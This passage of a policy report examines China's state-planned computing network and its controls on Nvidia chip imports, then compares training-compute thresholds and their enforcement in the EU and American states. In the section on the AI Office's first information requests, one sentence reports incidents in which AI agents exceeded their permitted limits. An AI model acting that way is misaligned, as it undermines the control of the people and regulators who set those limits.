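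Senior leaders have since given the plan higher priority. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for stronger central planning and a unified network, according to *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (People's Daily, 2026). In October the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued joint guidelines for it. In November three central agencies issued a roadmap that calls for faster links between hubs and the places that need their computing power, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

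The central government may also start paying for much more of the construction. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report on a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years, mainly from government borrowing. The state companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the new data centres. The plan was at an early stage and excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. If Beijing adopts it, provinces will have much less influence over what gets built because they will no longer be providing the money.

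### Why spare capacity is hard to pool

Distance limits what western data centres can do. The 2022 programme aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. If that covers a signal's journey there and back, it allows at most 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre each way. Zhongwei is over 1,200 kilometres from Beijing, so a round trip takes at least 12 milliseconds. Karamay, a city in Xinjiang with a large data-centre park, is about 3,500 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip would take at least 35 milliseconds even if the network improved.

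The head of the National Data Administration said in August 2024 that links between eastern and western hubs had met the latency target. A year later, a project manager told Reuters that many remote facilities had not. Both may be right, since the hubs probably have better connections than other sites. An extra 35 milliseconds will not be noticeable to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, but it would matter in financial trading.

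Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites must constantly exchange data. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, writes in the party journal Qiushi that on traditional networks, losing 0.5 per cent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 per cent cuts it almost to zero. His article, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, also reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. Liu's laboratory develops networks for linking distant sites, so independent tests would be more convincing. If the result holds for large models, China could make up for some of its shortage of advanced chips by combining smaller clusters.

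The chips in many centres come from different makers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and use different software. An engineer may have to rewrite a program before it will run on another company's chip. Mixing chips in one training run also wastes some of the faster chips' capacity. Suppose 100 chips take one second for each step and another 100 take two. If all 200 get equal shares of the work, the fast chips spend half their time waiting. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but they then have to keep adjusting the balance.

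Chen proposes that customers state only how much computing power and network capacity they need and let the cloud choose the hardware. That could work for small, separate jobs, which the system can send to whichever chips suit them. The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* quotes an unnamed National Data Administration official who listed weak scheduling, poor transmission and inadequate security among the remaining problems.

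### Permission to buy foreign chips

Beijing delegated many of the decisions about where to build data centres, but it keeps tight control over purchases of Nvidia's chips. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They also stopped the largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and claimed that domestic chips were now as good, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews.

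State-funded data centres face stricter rules. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The restriction may have worsened the problem that Study Times later described, because it limited state-funded centres to less powerful chips.

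Private companies can apply to buy Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has changed its mind several times:

- **January 2026:** Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and customs officers were blocking imports. Beijing then approved over 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Metaverse Post's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026).
- **May:** Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none, because buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)).
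- **July:** Officials told companies they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be below 200,000.
- **August:** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). By then Washington would let each buy up to 100,000, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, notes that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

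By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so together these chips had a capacity of about 594,000 petaflops, or 23 per cent of China's official total that September. Beijing was now doing more than BIS to keep H200s off the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping them to China in November, though it gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

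Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips so that the makers can afford to improve them and programmers get used to writing software for them. Each AI company gains little by helping to reach that goal, and loses time if it trains on slower hardware. The central government therefore has a reason to overrule companies even if they know their own needs better. It also fears that American chips might have hidden weaknesses. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links this fear to the requirement that H200s pass through the United States before reaching China.

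The companies' strongest argument is that they need Nvidia's chips to train models. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, reports that they increasingly run finished models on Chinese chips but still mostly train on Nvidia's. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes analysts who saw the July decision as temporary relief from this bottleneck and self-sufficiency as still the main goal.

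The NDRC has to approve each purchase, and it relies partly on what companies say they need. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, as did the American agencies that asked for too much steel in 1943. Officials have discussed making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each order of H200s. This would support Chinese chip makers and also make exaggeration expensive. If the ratio were one to one, a company that asked for 10,000 more H200s than it needed would also have to pay for 10,000 extra Chinese chips.

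Letting companies use H200s in Hong Kong is a compromise that gives them some of the computing power they want, while mainland data centres still have to rely mostly on Chinese chips. But Hong Kong has little spare electricity or data-centre space, so it could not easily accommodate hundreds of thousands of chips. If it could, companies could do more of their work there and would need fewer Chinese chips.

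### Did competition between provinces work?

According to the theory of regional competition, provinces should try harder when the central government can compare their results. Inner Mongolia, the best example in its favour, nearly quadrupled its computing power in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), a Xinhua state news agency story, says about 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies now operate there. Signals from Ulanqab reach Beijing in under 5 milliseconds. According to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, the price of electricity for data centres in Inner Mongolia is about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta.

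Good officials can take only part of the credit, because Inner Mongolia is also windy, cold and close to Beijing, and the central government had named it a hub. Xinjiang is a better test because it is not one of the eight hubs. Its cities still compete for data centres, and AFPBB News' *新疆、計算インフラの配備を加速・中国* reports that 80 per cent of the computing power in Karamay's data-centre park serves companies in eastern China or abroad. Chinese data centres can earn money by serving other provinces, whereas Soviet regional councils tended to keep supplies for themselves. But Xinjiang also received most of the 12.4 billion yuan of state investment that Reuters counted in early 2025, so its growth does not prove that customers wanted to be there.

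Cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of chips. A site with 8,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. Saving 0.45 yuan per kilowatt-hour would cut the annual bill by about 39 million yuan ($6 million). At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $250 million, or $50 million a year if they last five years. If a remote location leaves an extra 12 per cent of the chips idle, the saving disappears.

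The idle centres and cancelled projects are evidence against the theory, or at least against the way China applied it. Provinces competed mainly to build because officials could show their superiors new buildings, racks and petaflops long before anyone knew whether customers would come, and someone else might have to repay the debt. Comparing provinces by paid use would reward finding customers instead, though a province could inflate that figure by telling its own state companies to rent the machines.

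Some data centres built early may still prove useful. China's AI computing power grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), and Chinese AI companies still could not get enough. A building with a strong grid connection can stand empty for a few years and be fitted with new chips when customers arrive, but chips bought in 2024 lose much of their value while they sit unused.

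## Training-compute thresholds in the European Union and the American states

Unlike China's central government, European and American governments let companies make most decisions about buying chips and building data centres within their borders. They use training compute mainly as a sign that a model may pose risks. Once a training run passes a set number of operations, the developer may have to notify the authorities, test the model or publish a safety plan.

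### Estimating a training run

A threshold in FLOP is useful only if developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it. For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

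6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

A regulator can check this against the number of chips and how long they ran. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 35 days for this run.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the main European threshold, for a run that actually used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer has to keep monitoring the total during training and notify the Commission if it turns out to exceed the threshold.

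The Commission's count of training compute includes the operations that produced private synthetic training data, even data the developer threw away. It leaves out failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate. A small model can therefore owe much of its ability to compute that doesn't count towards its total. All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, whereas TPP, the American measure for chips, gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits.

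### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

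The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.

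A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it has to supply the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not justify an exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities or impact. This power makes the European threshold harder to avoid than the early American limits on chips, which Nvidia got around by changing its products.

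### Why the Commission enforces these rules

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that employers use to sort job applications.

The European Commission (2025) warned that differing national responses could fragment the EU's internal market. National enforcement had already caused another problem under the EU's data protection law, which usually gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and other countries' regulators complained that the Irish authority was too slow. A single office for AI models prevents this kind of forum shopping and spares 27 countries from each having to hire specialists to examine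 the same few models.

The AI Office may not have enough specialists either. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. An EU law of July 2026 requires that the office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

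### The first requests for information

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrections. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

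The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

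A request can lead to an investigation, but it does not mean that a company has broken the law. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, links the requests to incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' reports.

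### What the 2026 Omnibus moved to the centre

The same law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave the AI Office exclusive control over two groups of AI systems, in addition to the models themselves:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or another company in the same group
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine

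If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Spanish start-up builds recruitment software on the same model, the Spanish authority supervises the software. National authorities also retain supervision of AI systems for critical infrastructure, the police, border control, banks and courts, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the Omnibus, AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices. They must first inform the national authority, which must help them if the company resists, using the police if necessary. A national judge may have to authorise the visit but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary. A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's control can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will,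 so a country could wait months for action against a system that is harming its citizens.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason was that countries had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. This supports the argument for central enforcement, but technical standards were late too.

### Who gets Europe's public computers

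Europe divides control differently when it allocates publicly funded computing time. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, more than 30 countries and private members, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Each funder receives computing time roughly in proportion to its contribution, with the EU's share capped at half. On the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC allocates half the time to applicants from across Europe. The countries that paid the rest of the cost divide the other half, and each allocates its share by its own rules.

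A governing board of the Commission and the participating countries sets the conditions for the EU's share. Researchers apply through competitions, and outside experts assess the larger proposals. Companies can apply through a separate programme for AI, which has a fast procedure for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a fuller review for larger ones. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 50,000 GPU-hours would provide about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, so the programme is more suitable for companies that adapt existing models than for those that want to train a leading one.

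A country that thinks the common competition neglects its universities can still give them computing time from its own share. But because nobody compares all the applications, one country may have time to spare while a better project elsewhere gets none.

### The American federal threshold

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the federal government. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because officials feared that even a fairly small one could help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

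Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that also authorizes priority ratings for industrial orders. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making developers report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Trump could do this because Congress had never passed the threshold into law. Changing the principle behind the European threshold would take a new EU law.

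### California, New York and Illinois

States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

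| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
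| Who enforces | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach and adds independent audits of large developers. Without audits, a state mostly has to rely on what developers publish about themselves.

The model in the earlier example, trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would fall under the stricter European duties but not under the American state laws. The fines differ even more than the thresholds. A million-dollar fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the American laws depend more on publicity and on employees who report violations.

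Developers face few binding duties in most other places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined countries and regions without a leading AI developer and found none outside the EU that legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### The fight over pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Many technology companies and the Trump administration want Congress to pass a law that pre-empts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at pre-emption also failed, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports.

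In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had not completed the review of state laws that was due within 90 days, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

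The threat of a lawsuit may work anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026) notes that the proposal would still let local authorities decide where data centres go. States and cities would therefore keep some control over data centres but lose control over the models that companies train in them.

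US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the work on a federal law. Their June draft, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have undergone independent audits every six months and risked fines of up to $1 million a day. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

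On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ban into a minimum standard, or "floor", so that stronger state laws would survive. The bill's new text was not public at the end of the month. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 30 Democratic governors after the elections and think states may act faster than Congress. At the beginning of December 2026, no federal law overrode the states' rules for AI developers.

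A federal floor would let states pass stronger rules, but it would not always be clear which rules were stronger. If federal law required a detailed incident report within 72 hours and a state required a short one within 24, a court might have to decide which rule protected people better.

### Uniform rules or experiments

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states. He told a December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can keep to do so. He also warned that small businesses would suffer most, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax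 revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption.

These arguments apply better to state AI laws in general than to the compute thresholds. Small businesses do not train models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the few companies that do can afford to follow two or three similar laws. When the laws set different deadlines, these companies can usually comply with all of them by meeting the shortest one.

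A stronger argument for federal control is that developers usually release the same model nationwide. The strictest large state can therefore set the rules for people who have no vote there, and a lenient state can leave its neighbours exposed to a dangerous model. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California accepts similar reasoning within its borders, since SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on the same risks.

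Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that a three-year freeze was "a lifetime in AI". States can experiment to learn which reports are useful and whether auditors get the access they need, and Congress can copy what works. These experiments are unlikely to show which law best prevents a catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare and one model can affect every state at once.

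The EU centralised enforcement before most of its members had their own rules for AI models, so few national officials had powers to lose. To pre-empt state AI laws, Congress would now have to take powers from states that are already using them. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

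### Why thresholds age badly

The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, matching a model that takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today will take 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, which is well below the European threshold.

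As developers' budgets grow, a growing number of ordinary models cross the threshold. Only a few models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on that figure in late 2023. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A fixed threshold can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. It also excludes the compute a model uses after training, although some models give much better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

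Supporters reply that compute is only a first filter. Developers can estimate it before a model exists, but nobody can test a model's abilities until training is well under way. This is a good reason to use compute to choose which models to examine, but not to assume that models below the threshold are safe.

The European Commission can change the threshold without a full new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Its official text of *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> in July 2026. The Commission can also exempt a large but outdated model, because the law defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models at the time.

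In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California probably could not lower its threshold to cover smaller models, however capable they became, though it probably could under Trahan's proposed floor.
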